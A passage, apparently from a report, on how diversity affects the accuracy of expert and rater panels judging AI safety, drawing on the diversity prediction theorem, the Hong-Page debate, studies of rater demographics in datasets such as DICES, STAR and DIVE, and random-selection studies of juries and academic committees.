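The evaluators who answered 5, 15 and 34 are individually less accurate on average than those who answered 8, 10 and 12, yet their panel is far more accurate. The evaluator who answered 34 overestimated the risk, which offset most of the other two evaluators' underestimates. In the panel that answered 8, 10 and 12, everyone guessed too low, so their errors did not offset each other.

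More variety doesn't always help, though. The estimates 0, 10 and 20 are more spread out than 8, 10 and 12, but both sets have a mean of 10, so the group's error is the same. The extra spread raises the variance and the average individual error by 64 each. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that people sometimes read the theorem as proof that more diversity reduces a group's error. The theorem is an identity, true of any set of numbers, so it can't show what will happen when an organiser replaces one member with another. The replacement helps only if it increases the variance by more than it increases the average individual error.

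Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles. If the members' own errors are small, the panel's error must be small too. A large variance doesn't guarantee a small panel error, because a squared error can't be negative, so the members' average error must be at least as large as the variance. Page's advice that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability" is therefore misleading, even though he is right that the two terms have equal weight in the equation.

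The theorem also promises less than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the mean is never worse than the members' average squared error, but it can be worse than most of the members. In the table's last row, two evaluators are exactly right and the third pulls the mean ten points away from the truth. (The median, to which the theorem doesn't apply, would have been correct.)

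The mean of a panel's forecasts is sometimes more accurate than any member's own forecast. Page took seven published forecasts of the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. Summed over the top dozen picks, the forecasters' squared errors averaged 137.3. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 102.9, gives the squared error of the mean forecast, 34.4. The best single forecaster had a squared error of 75. Page warns that such a result is unusual.

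The same equation helps explain how discussion changes a panel's accuracy. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies it before and after discussion and finds that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in the variance of the estimates. Suppose the evaluators who answered 5, 15 and 34 confer and move to 14, 15 and 16. Their average squared error falls from 148.7 to 25.7, but the squared error of their mean rises from 4 to 25 because they lost the high estimate that had balanced the low ones. A panel that measured only its members' improvement would miss this decline in its collective accuracy.

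### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

An organiser can estimate in advance how strongly panel members' errors tend to correlate across many questions, though nobody can calculate the panel's error on a particular question until the true answer is known. A correlation of 0 means that one member's error gives no clue to another's, while a correlation of 1 means that members whose errors are typically the same size all make the same mistake every time.

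Suppose that each of *n* members makes errors with variance *s*² and that the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The sum of the errors has a variance of *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*², where the second term counts every pair of members twice. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the panel's mean:

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

As the panel grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* does not change. The average of *n* independent experts' estimates would have a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the panel's average is as precise as that of *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent experts. Averaging the diversity prediction theorem over many questions gives the same result, because estimates tend to lie further apart when their errors are less correlated.

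| Experts on the panel | Worth in independent experts, correlation 0.1 | Worth in independent experts, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 judge better together than any number of equally accurate experts whose errors correlate at 0.3. This is the best mathematical argument for a varied panel. With ten members, reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 would still improve the panel's judgment if it meant accepting people whose typical errors were up to about 39% larger. If their errors were twice as large, the more uniform panel would be better.

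Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a more general form of this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". In practice, the bounds depend on how much experts' errors correlate, which can be measured only on questions with known answers.

In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) used questions with known answers from expert panels run by Delft University of Technology. They recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth, then measured how strongly these results correlated between experts. In a study of atmospheric dispersion for the American nuclear regulator and the European Commission, the average correlation among eight experts was about 0.55. If the sizes of their errors correlated as strongly as the directions, the eight were equivalent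 to about 1.6 independent experts.

All eight experts erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 questions, too low on eight and too high on two. If they had erred independently, each at their own usual rate, this would be expected on fewer than one question.

Other panels were less uniform. Five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents had an average correlation of 0.32, and Kallen and Cooke rejected independence for only 12 of the 26 panels they tested. They had expected more dependence, but most panels that answered few questions passed the test, perhaps because there was too little data to detect dependence. None of these experts judged AI systems, so the figures show only that correlations of 0.3 or more occur in expert panels.

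#### A bias common to everyone

The formula for the variance covers errors that average out to zero over many questions. A constant tilt that the whole panel shares adds its own square to the expected error, whatever the panel's size. If each member's errors typically vary by 10 percentage points, correlate at 0.3 and come on top of a shared tilt of 5 points, the expected squared error of the mean is:

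25 + 100[0.3 + 0.7/*n*]

That gives 62 for ten members, 55.7 for a hundred, and never less than 55. The 55 consists of 25 from the constant tilt and 30 from mistakes that members tend to make together on particular questions.

Adding different members can reduce a panel's shared bias only if they err in a different direction. If half the panel overestimates by 5 points and the other half underestimates by 5, the errors cancel in the mean. If the new members come from a different profession but also overestimate by 5, the bias stays the same. The biosecurity experts and superforecasters had this problem, because both groups' virology forecasts gave dates that were too late.

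### Majority votes

Some panels vote instead of averaging numbers. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each evaluator is right 60% of the time, the majority verdict of a panel of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and that of a panel of 101 about 98%. If each is right less than half the time, a larger group is less likely to reach the correct verdict.

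Condorcet's conclusion fails when the voters' errors depend on one another. Suppose the evaluators are still right 60% of the time overall, but one case in five contains a misleading detail that fools nearly everyone. Each evaluator is right 20% of the time on those cases and 70% of the time on the rest. A panel of 101 will then be right only about 80% of the time, because its majority gets almost all the ordinary cases right and almost all the misleading ones wrong. Even a majority of 11 has only about a 1% chance of being right on a misleading case, which is worse than a single evaluator. The panel could therefore be nearly unanimous on the cases where it is least reliable. Adding people whom the misleading detail doesn't fool would help, if there were enough of them to change the majority.

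### Does diversity trump ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page compared a team of the best individual problem solvers with a team picked at random, and the random team did better. Page later summarised the finding as "diversity trumps ability". People have since cited the finding to support university diversity requirements and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

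The evidence came mainly from a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues rebuilt in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random score from 1 to 100, and the aim is to find a high score. Each solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 that starts at point 112 checks point 115 and moves there if the score is higher. It then checks 7 points ahead, then 12, and repeats the cycle until none of its steps finds a higher score. The next member of the team continues from that point, and the team stops when no member can find a higher score.

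Grim and colleagues ranked all 1,320 solvers by how well they did alone, then compared teams of the top nine with teams of nine chosen at random on 1,000 rings. The random teams averaged 94.82 and the top teams 92.53, and the random teams won 97.6% of the time. The top solvers lost because they were too alike. On one ring, all nine had steps of 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve step lengths. When one was stuck, the others usually were too.

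Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Page lists four conditions under which a random team almost always wins:

- The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution.
- Every solver has some relevant skill. Page's example is that anthropologists and economists let loose in a physics laboratory won't produce cold fusion.
- Whatever solution the team has reached, short of the best one, some solver in the pool can improve on it.
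- The pool is large, and the teams have more than a handful of members.

#### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two solutions had equal scores, which let every solver get stuck on a solution worse than the best one. Assuming that no two solutions have the same score repairs the proof.

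The charge of triviality is harder to dismiss. Thompson illustrated it with six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. Throwing the die 50 times will almost certainly produce a team with all six kinds. Throwing it 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best kind. By assumption, the six kinds together always find the answer, the best kind alone sometimes doesn't, and extra copies add nothing, so the random team must win. But an employer can't hire 50 identical people, and real people divide up work, as ten people painting a house would split up the walls.

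Thompson also doubted that diversity explained the simulation's result. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search, and she thought the simulation was another example of this.

Grim and colleagues found a flaw in that argument. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, they clearly beat the random teams. Coverage, which is a kind of diversity, explains the result better than randomness does. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Daniel Kuehn called Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading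 or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he found her discussion of randomness valuable.

These replies support the simulation more than its popular interpretation. On a random ring, the best solvers are just lucky, because a list of steps that works well on one ring is no more likely than any other to work well on the next. Someone whose skill didn't carry over from one chatbot to another would hardly count as an expert evaluator. Grim and colleagues therefore made the scores of neighbouring points more similar, which allowed skill to carry over between problems. Above a fairly low level of this similarity, the best solvers beat the random team, though by a small margin (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison).

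Other settings also affected which teams did better. Random teams regained the advantage when solvers had a wider range of steps to draw on, or when all members searched at once and the team adopted the best result. Choosing the best performers worked better for small teams and choosing for variety worked better for larger ones, though in many respects mixed teams did better than either extreme. Romaniega changed the assumptions in another way, including by excluding clones, and proved the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a further replication and concludes that the models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

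The best individuals don't necessarily make the best team. This probably applies best to red teaming, which is a search for weaknesses. Red team members who all know the same tricks will get stuck in the same places, and when one finds a new weakness, the others can usually recognise it and build on it. The point applies less well to reviewing a safety case, where the panel may be unable to tell whether a new objection is an improvement. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems.

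### From different people to different errors

In the simulation, diversity means different lists of step lengths, and in the formulas it means estimates that spread out or errors that don't correlate. None of these definitions mentions gender, ethnicity, nationality or profession. When Hong and Page's paper appeared, the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that diversity in their sense didn't necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

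A panel with varied identities will reach a more accurate verdict only if three further things are true. First, people from the different groups must judge the material differently. Second, their errors must be less correlated, which can fail even when their judgements differ. If one group scores every answer two points lower than another but both overlook the same dangers, their errors will still rise and fall together. Third, the newcomers' errors must not be large enough to cancel the gain. The mathematics can't establish whether these conditions hold, so an organiser needs data on real raters and panels.

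Page thinks the link often exists, because people's training and experience shape how they approach a problem, but he calls it "subtle and mysterious". He expects it to be more direct in public policy, where life experience affects how people see an issue, than in technical work. By that reasoning, varied backgrounds should matter more when a panel judges how a chatbot treats people in distress than when it checks whether a model can write working malware. This conjecture is plausible, but Page offers no measurements to support it.

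He also warns against using broad categories as a proxy for differences in thinking. A company that hired only African American engineers who had all studied at Berkeley and attended the same summer programme might look more diverse while its staff thought alike. A similar concern applies to the five members of the EU's scientific panel with ties to one Cambridge research centre. Conversely, two evaluators of the same age, sex and nationality may make unrelated mistakes because one trained as a nurse and the other as a security engineer.

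### When there is no true value

Every result above assumes that the panel is looking for an answer that doesn't depend on what its members want. The diversity prediction theorem requires a true value *T*, Condorcet's theorem requires a correct verdict, and Hong and Page's solvers must all agree on which of two solutions is better. Romaniega lists that agreement as the first assumption behind their theorem. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025) makes a similar objection to models of scientific research, which assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach.

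The assumption that there is a true score *T* fails when evaluators disagree about values. We can still calculate the mean and variance of the four evaluators' scores for the chatbot's answer to a distressed user, but without *T* the mean has no error for diversity to reduce. Using one side's preferred score as *T* would only measure how far everyone else was from agreeing with that side. The mean might be a good compromise because it has the smallest total squared distance from the four scores, but whether to compromise is also a question of values.

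A more varied panel can still change such a verdict. Four evaluators who all wanted the chatbot to keep listening would score the answer highly and see no dispute, while a mixed panel would reveal one. The reason to include both sides is then legitimacy. A panel can, however, test any factual belief behind the dispute. If some evaluators favour a referral to a crisis line because they expect more users to get help that way, they are predicting behaviour, and their errors can cancel out or compound like any others.

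## Do raters from different social groups judge AI safety differently?

Google researchers built a dataset called DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) to find out whether people's backgrounds affect how safe they think a chatbot is. The first condition for a varied panel to be more accurate is that people from different groups judge the same material differently, and DICES and the studies that followed it provide evidence on whether they do. Most of the raters were paid members of the public, not professional experts.

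### Google's chatbot studies

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 96 raters in India and the United States judge a chatbot's last reply in 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke it into giving an unsafe answer. About 40 people rated each conversation, whereas safety datasets commonly use three to five. The raters split almost evenly on around a quarter of the conversations. Three people picked at random from an evenly split group will all agree a quarter of the time, so a small panel can easily make a disputed case look settled.

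Some of the disagreement was noise. The researchers repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 raters took part both times. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, which may be a tiny share of thousands, but one changed 3,199. Ratings also differed by group. Women's ratings resembled other women's more than men's, and Americans' resembled other Americans' more than Indians'.

For the second part of the dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans to rate another 350 conversations. They dropped 19 for careless work, which left 57 women and 47 men, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Everyone rated every conversation, so nobody could look strict merely because they had received a worse batch. (Niu and colleagues have since reanalysed DICES to measure the raters' severity.)

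Each rater answered 16 questions about a reply, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" counted as a judgment that the reply was unsafe. Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to a random 2% of the questions would mark about 28% of safe replies as unsafe. A difference between two groups could therefore partly reflect how carefully their members worked.

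#### Ethnicity in combination with other factors

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts together in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In their opening example, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. A few of the 350 conversations would show a gap that large by chance, but the history of lynching in America makes a real difference plausible here.

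Homan and colleagues estimated how safety ratings vary with ethnicity, gender, age and education, using a statistical model that accounts for each rater's general strictness and how bad each conversation is. Across all the conversations, ethnicity made no clear difference on its own and mattered mainly in combination with other factors, such as gender. Among white and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men did, while among East Asian raters women reported fewer.

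Ratings also depended on the severity of the conversation, more so for Indigenous raters than for white raters. The estimated chance in the model of an Indigenous rater calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% when experts had labelled it benign to 53% when they had labelled it extreme. For white raters, it rose by only 11 points.

These combinations include few raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, and the category covered peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were about three times as likely as white raters to report a problem, but the plausible range, 0.79 to 15.71 times, includes no difference. The result for South Asian women may instead reflect where raters lived. More than half the raters of the first 990 conversations lived in India,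 and the model had no term for country, so it could not separate the effect of being South Asian from that of living in India.

The paper also contradicts itself on age. According to one passage, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart and the discussion, younger raters reported more problems. The paper does not isolate how much of the variation in ratings demographics explain. The factors in its models accounted for roughly 27 to 30% of that variation, but they included either the severity of the conversation or the round of data collection, and the last round used different conversations.

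Before the analysis, the researchers removed 31 raters they considered unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They checked each case by hand, but a filter like this can still remove sincere dissenters along with careless workers, which would make any group with unusual views look more like the others.

### Judging attacks on one's own group

Raters' backgrounds seem most likely to matter when they judge insults aimed at their own group. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They had 225 people try to make a language model break safety rules in 8,360 conversations. Some were told to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Asian men. Members of the targeted group normally judged whether the model had broken the rule, but the researchers gave some of these conversations to people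 outside the group for comparison.

Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. For hate speech, the figures were 50% and 41%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall figure for outsiders comes from the paper's table. The paper's text gives it as 30%, but 39% fits the separate results better.

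The outsiders' combined rate of 39% looks slightly wrong, because they found violations in 41% of conversations for each of the two rules, and the combined rate shouldn't be lower than both. The overall gap between the two kinds of rater may be closer to four points than six. The comparison is also rough because only 17% of the conversations went to both.

The raters' written reasons suggest the two groups noticed different things. People from the targeted group more often objected to indirect allusions and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something hateful and the model failed to challenge it. If this impression is right, a panel made up entirely of either group would miss some problems.

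Weidinger and colleagues treat first-hand experience of prejudice as a form of expertise, and argue that the people targeted have the more legitimate view of what offends them. That argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap between groups. But a higher rate of reported violations is ambiguous evidence of accuracy, because no independent test established which verdicts were correct.

Members of the targeted group do not always see more harm than outsiders. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings of toxic content by insiders and outsiders in the United States. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ones to content about Asians. *ModelCitizens* suggests that outsiders may overestimate harm to groups whose mistreatment gets a lot of public attention. Calling this an overestimate assumes the insiders are right, but the result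 shows that matching raters to the targeted group won't reliably make a panel stricter.

Members of each group made half of the attacks on that group, and they were about as successful as outsiders at making the model misbehave, with no significant difference between the two. Weidinger and colleagues had expected insiders' attacks to be more realistic, but a more realistic attack isn't necessarily more likely to work.

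### Images, and the views of trained raters

In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues extended this work to AI-generated images with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited people in the United States and Britain from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and kept 637 after quality checks. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 images with the prompts that produced them, and scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

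The table shows how often a rater from the first group would give a higher score than a rater from the second. If the two groups scored alike, the figure would be 50%.

| Comparison | Harmful to you? | Harmful to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All these differences are statistically significant, including the age difference, which is far too small to matter when choosing a panel. A study with almost 32,000 responses can detect differences that small.

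The gaps also depended on the wording of the question, and narrowed when people guessed what others would think. *Just a strange pic* (2025) likewise found that men and white raters showed a larger difference than women and non-white raters between the harm they saw themselves and the harm they expected others to see. Asking whether an image would offend "people" may therefore hide some of the diversity among the recruited raters.

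Members of the same group did not agree much more with each other than with everyone else. On a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, agreement among Black raters was 0.26, compared with 0.23 between Black raters and others. The gap was largest for Black Generation Z raters, whose agreement was 0.33 with each other and 0.24 with others. All these figures are far below the usual standard for reliable ratings.

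Small differences between groups can still change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, drawn either from one group or from everyone outside it. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images in the bias category that panels from outside the group tended to pass. That is about 6% of the 450 images in the category.

#### Policy raters and the public

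Five trained raters had already judged each DIVE image against a safety policy. By majority vote, these *policy raters* considered 24% of the images unsafe. They often missed biased images that the public pool found harmful, but missed fewer violent or sexually explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that conventional safety evaluations may miss harms that a diverse pool is better at detecting.

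That is plausible, but the comparison can't show why the policy raters differed. Their training might have taught them to overlook subtle stereotypes, or most of them might have come from groups that the stereotypes didn't target. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of expertise and background because they didn't have the policy raters' demographic details. The tasks also differed, since the policy raters applied a policy while the public gave personal opinions. In addition, the researchers used the higher of each person's two harm scores, which makes the public look more sensitive.

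The choice of images exaggerates the gap further, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked ones that had divided earlier judges. In the original collection, the person who submitted the image and all five policy raters had agreed that 44% of the images were unsafe. That was true of only 5.5% of the DIVE images. For another 37%, the submitter had considered the image unsafe and every policy rater had considered it safe. Because the study selected so many images that every policy rater had considered safe, it can't show how often policy raters miss problems in ordinary work.

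In DICES, by contrast, Google's in-house safety specialists were stricter than the public raters. The specialists disagreed with the majority of the public raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, the specialists said unsafe and the public said safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Training evidently doesn't make people more lenient in general. To separate the effects of training and background, researchers would need trained and untrained people from each social group to answer the same questions about the same material.

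### Recruiting for experience and prompting people to use it

People recruited for their lived experience won't necessarily draw on it when they rate. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested recruitment and prompting separately. Their 104 raters each judged ten invented social media posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. Half had relevant experience, according to their profiles on a recruitment website. For the posts about immigration, for example, these raters had migrated.

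Raters recruited for relevant experience felt that the posts had more to do with their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from those of other raters (*p* = .61).

Prompting people to recall their experience did raise their harm ratings. Before seeing any posts, 60 of the 104 raters read a short story about a public dispute and talked to a chatbot about their own experiences. A language model turned each conversation into a first-person account, which the rater could reread while judging the posts. This group's harm ratings averaged 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.78 for the 44 raters who went straight to the posts (*p* = .029). Agreement among raters fell from an already very low alpha of 0.111 to 0.066.

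Munir and colleagues conclude that relevant experience is more like a state that a task can activate than a fixed trait. In a sample of 24 raters, those recruited because they lacked the relevant experience mentioned some part of their background in 48% of their explanations after prompting, compared with 10% without it. They often drew on something the recruiters hadn't screened for, such as social class or where they grew up.

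The higher ratings could also be a *demand effect*, in which people who have just spent several minutes discussing their experiences guess that the researchers expect them to find more harm, and rate accordingly. Munir and colleagues reply that people following the same cue should have given more similar ratings, but the ratings became more spread out. This is only a partial answer, because ratings can also spread out if some people follow a cue and others ignore it. A better comparison group would have had a conversation of the same length about an unrelated topic.

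The posts were also far from typical. Munir and colleagues wrote them to sound like ordinary opinions, without slurs or threats, and kept only those that someone with relevant experience might read differently. They therefore describe the effects they measured as an upper bound on what prompting would do with typical posts. The choice of posts also helps explain the low agreement.

The same choice makes it more surprising that the study found no effect of recruiting for lived experience, since such experience should have mattered most for these posts. But with 52 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. The screening was also crude. It counted every woman as having relevant experience for posts about gender and sexuality, and seven of the 52 people recruited for lacking experience said they had it.

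Prompting also had effects that don't show up in the average. On posts about gender, the average harm rating fell only from 2.94 to 2.88, but individual ratings spread out more than on any other topic, apparently because some raters became more worried and others less. A few raters said they had never encountered a supposedly coded phrase in their own communities, and took this as a reason to read it as innocent.

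### Predicting an individual's ratings

If social groups strongly shaped judgements, a person's demographic profile should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 2,614 American raters and five datasets, including the 350 conversations from DICES. They trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict how each person would rate a given text. One version received only the text. A second added the person's age, gender, race and education. A third instead added an identification number, which let the model learn the person's habits from their other ratings.

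For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, but identification numbers improved them much more. Using both worked no better than using identification numbers alone. For people who were not in the training data, demographics hardly improved the predictions.

Orlikowski and colleagues then worked out why demographics had seemed useful in the first test. The improvement came mainly from raters with a unique profile, such as the only Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree, because the profile identified the individual rater. Profiles shared by many raters gave no consistent benefit.

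The earlier paper *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for toxic content. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Even if women rate content as slightly more toxic than men do on average, a particular woman may not be stricter than a particular man.

The experiments used four broad traits, and the safety task had data from only 86 people, so the model could have missed a real pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein got the opposite result in 2023, when demographics predicted ratings better than identification numbers did.

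Other methods give similar results. In *PluriHarms*, ten of the 13 recorded rater traits had a statistically significant link with harm ratings, but together the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation. Accounting for interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%. These percentages understate the role of background, because most of the variation came from some prompts being more harmful than others, which no rater trait could explain.

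It is fairer to ask how much of the difference *between raters* their backgrounds explain. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates this for eight datasets, including DIVE and the larger part of DICES. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the predictions in six of the eight. On average, they accounted for 5.25% of the variation in raters' general strictness, leaving roughly 95% among people whom the demographic categories treated as alike. Raters' broad cultural region accounted for about the same share as these demographics.

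Better predictors of ratings are hard to find. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity ratings were whether raters minded seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. These attitudes to a specific post are almost the same as the rating itself, so they wouldn't help an organiser choose raters in advance.

### How averages can differ when most variation is within groups

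A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting an individual rater's scores, as an invented example shows. Each number in the example is one rater's average harm score across many answers.

| Group | Raters' scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Second | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 |

The second group's average is one point higher, but the variance within each group is 5, and the difference between the group averages adds only 0.25. Group membership therefore accounts for about 5% of the total variance (0.25 out of 5.25), close to the average that Saakyan and colleagues found. If we pick one rater from each group, the rater from the second group is stricter in 10 of the 16 possible pairs, or 62.5%.

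Now suppose each row shows the mix of scores in a large population. Three people from the second population will have a higher average than three from the first about 71% of the time. With 25 people from each, this rises to about 94%, because individual differences largely cancel out and the difference between the groups remains. The makeup of a rater pool can therefore matter a great deal for a large dataset, even if knowing a rater's group does little to predict that person's scores.

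In a small panel, the choice of individuals matters more than their group. Replacing one of five raters with someone from the other population would move the panel's average by 0.2 points on average, while choosing a replacement from the same population would typically move it by about 0.6 points, up or down. An organiser who saw the verdict change after adding a woman or a Black evaluator could easily attribute the change to the person's group when it came from the individual.

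Averages over many items can also hide large differences on a few. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets were culturally sensitive, meaning that a panel chosen without regard to culture would probably call them safe, while people from at least one cultural region would call them unsafe. The conversation about the lynching tree may be such a case.

Oesterling and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inferred the safety rules that raters seemed to follow. Different demographic groups had partly different rules, which mattered mainly on items where the groups disagreed. The researchers caution that such differences don't show that identity *causes* a judgement and can't predict what a particular person will value. Group patterns are therefore more useful for finding items that deserve a closer look than for guessing how a candidate rater will vote.

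### From paid raters to professional experts

None of these studies compares professional specialists from different social groups. DICES used in-house specialists, DIVE used policy raters, and STAR used medical professionals and fact-checkers for some topics, but the published comparisons don't divide any of them by gender or ethnicity. The studies therefore provide no evidence on whether, for example, male and female virologists would disagree about the danger of a model's advice on viruses.

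Shared training might make social background matter less among specialists, because they learn the same facts and standards. But specialists with similar training can still disagree, as the three psychiatrists did. The differences found in these studies therefore aren't a reliable guide to the size of the differences on an expert panel.

The results apply best to panels that judge how an AI system treats people. Page also expected life experience to matter more in this kind of work than in technical work. The STAR raters who judged attacks on their own group were expert evaluators through lived experience, even if they had no professional training.

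The distinction between groups and individuals should also apply to professionals, because it doesn't depend on who the raters are. It probably matters more for them, since a safety panel may have five members, whereas DICES had 104 raters. With so few members, an organiser can't count on one person to represent the views of a gender or an ethnic group, and can't tell from the panel's scores whether that person's judgements are typical of the group.

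## What happened when other fields changed who sat on their panels?

Ratings by paid members of the public can't show what happens when someone from a different background joins a panel of professionals who have a decision to make. Panels whose members were chosen at random provide better evidence. If a lottery puts a woman on some committees and not on others, a consistent difference between their verdicts must result from who was drawn. Courts and universities have used random selection for their own reasons, and economists have studied the results.

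### One Black member of a Florida jury pool

In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) examined more than 700 felony trials held in Florida between 2000 and 2010. The judge and lawyers choose jurors from a pool of residents that the court summons. Because lawyers reject some candidates with the particular defendant in mind, the economists compared trials by the makeup of the pool, which varies from day to day more or less by chance.

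Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member. Comparing the juries that sat, rather than the pools, would have made race look much less important, because it would have mixed the jurors' influence with the lawyers' choices about who sat.

The Black member of the pool didn't necessarily join the jury. A prosecutor who uses a challenge on one candidate has fewer left for the others, so the makeup of the pool can affect the verdict by changing which people, of any race, end up on the jury. The trials also can't show which juries were more accurate, because nobody knows how many of the defendants were guilty. Equal conviction rates for Black and white defendants are the right result only if the evidence against both groups was equally strong on average.

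### Women on Italian and Spanish academic committees

Adding women to academic committees had no such effect. In Italy and Spain, candidates for associate and full professorships had to qualify before a national committee in their discipline. Each committee had five members in Italy and seven in Spain, drawn at random from eligible professors. *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) analysed about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators, from 2012 to 2014 in Italy and 2002 to 2006 in Spain. Roughly a third of the committees had no women and another third had one. Women very rarely formed a majority.

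In Italy, 35% of women qualified, compared with 38% of men. In Spain, the rates were 11% and 12%. Among candidates with similar research records, the gap was about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. Each additional woman on the committee widened the gap in Italy by an estimated 0.4 to 3.3 points. In Spain the effect was close to zero, with a plausible range from widening the gap by 1 point to narrowing it by 0.5.

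Committees with more women didn't pick better or worse candidates either. Candidates who qualified had similar research records whatever the committee's makeup, and in Spain they were about equally productive over the next five years.

Italy publishes individual evaluators' votes, so Bagues and colleagues could compare how men and women on the same committee voted. Women were 0.7 percentage points more likely than men to support a female candidate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with each additional woman on the committee, male evaluators became 1.2 percentage points less likely to support a female candidate, relative to a male one.

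Bagues and colleagues offer two explanations for the change in men's votes. Men on an all-male committee may feel a duty to guard against sexism and relax once a woman is present, which psychologists call a *licensing effect*. Alternatively, a woman's presence may make the men more conscious of being men. The voting data don't show which explanation is right, and the change is less certain than the overall result. It is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and in an analysis with fewer controls it is 0.8 points and not significant.

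The effect of adding a woman also depended on what the committee was judging. The table shows how many percentage points women's chances changed, relative to men's, with each additional woman on the committee. The figures are converted from the paper's estimates, and a dagger marks those that are statistically significant.

| Evaluations | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2.6† | −0.2 |
| Evaluators' research close to the candidate's | +0.2 | +1.2 |
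| Evaluators' research further from the candidate's | −3.6† | −1.8† |
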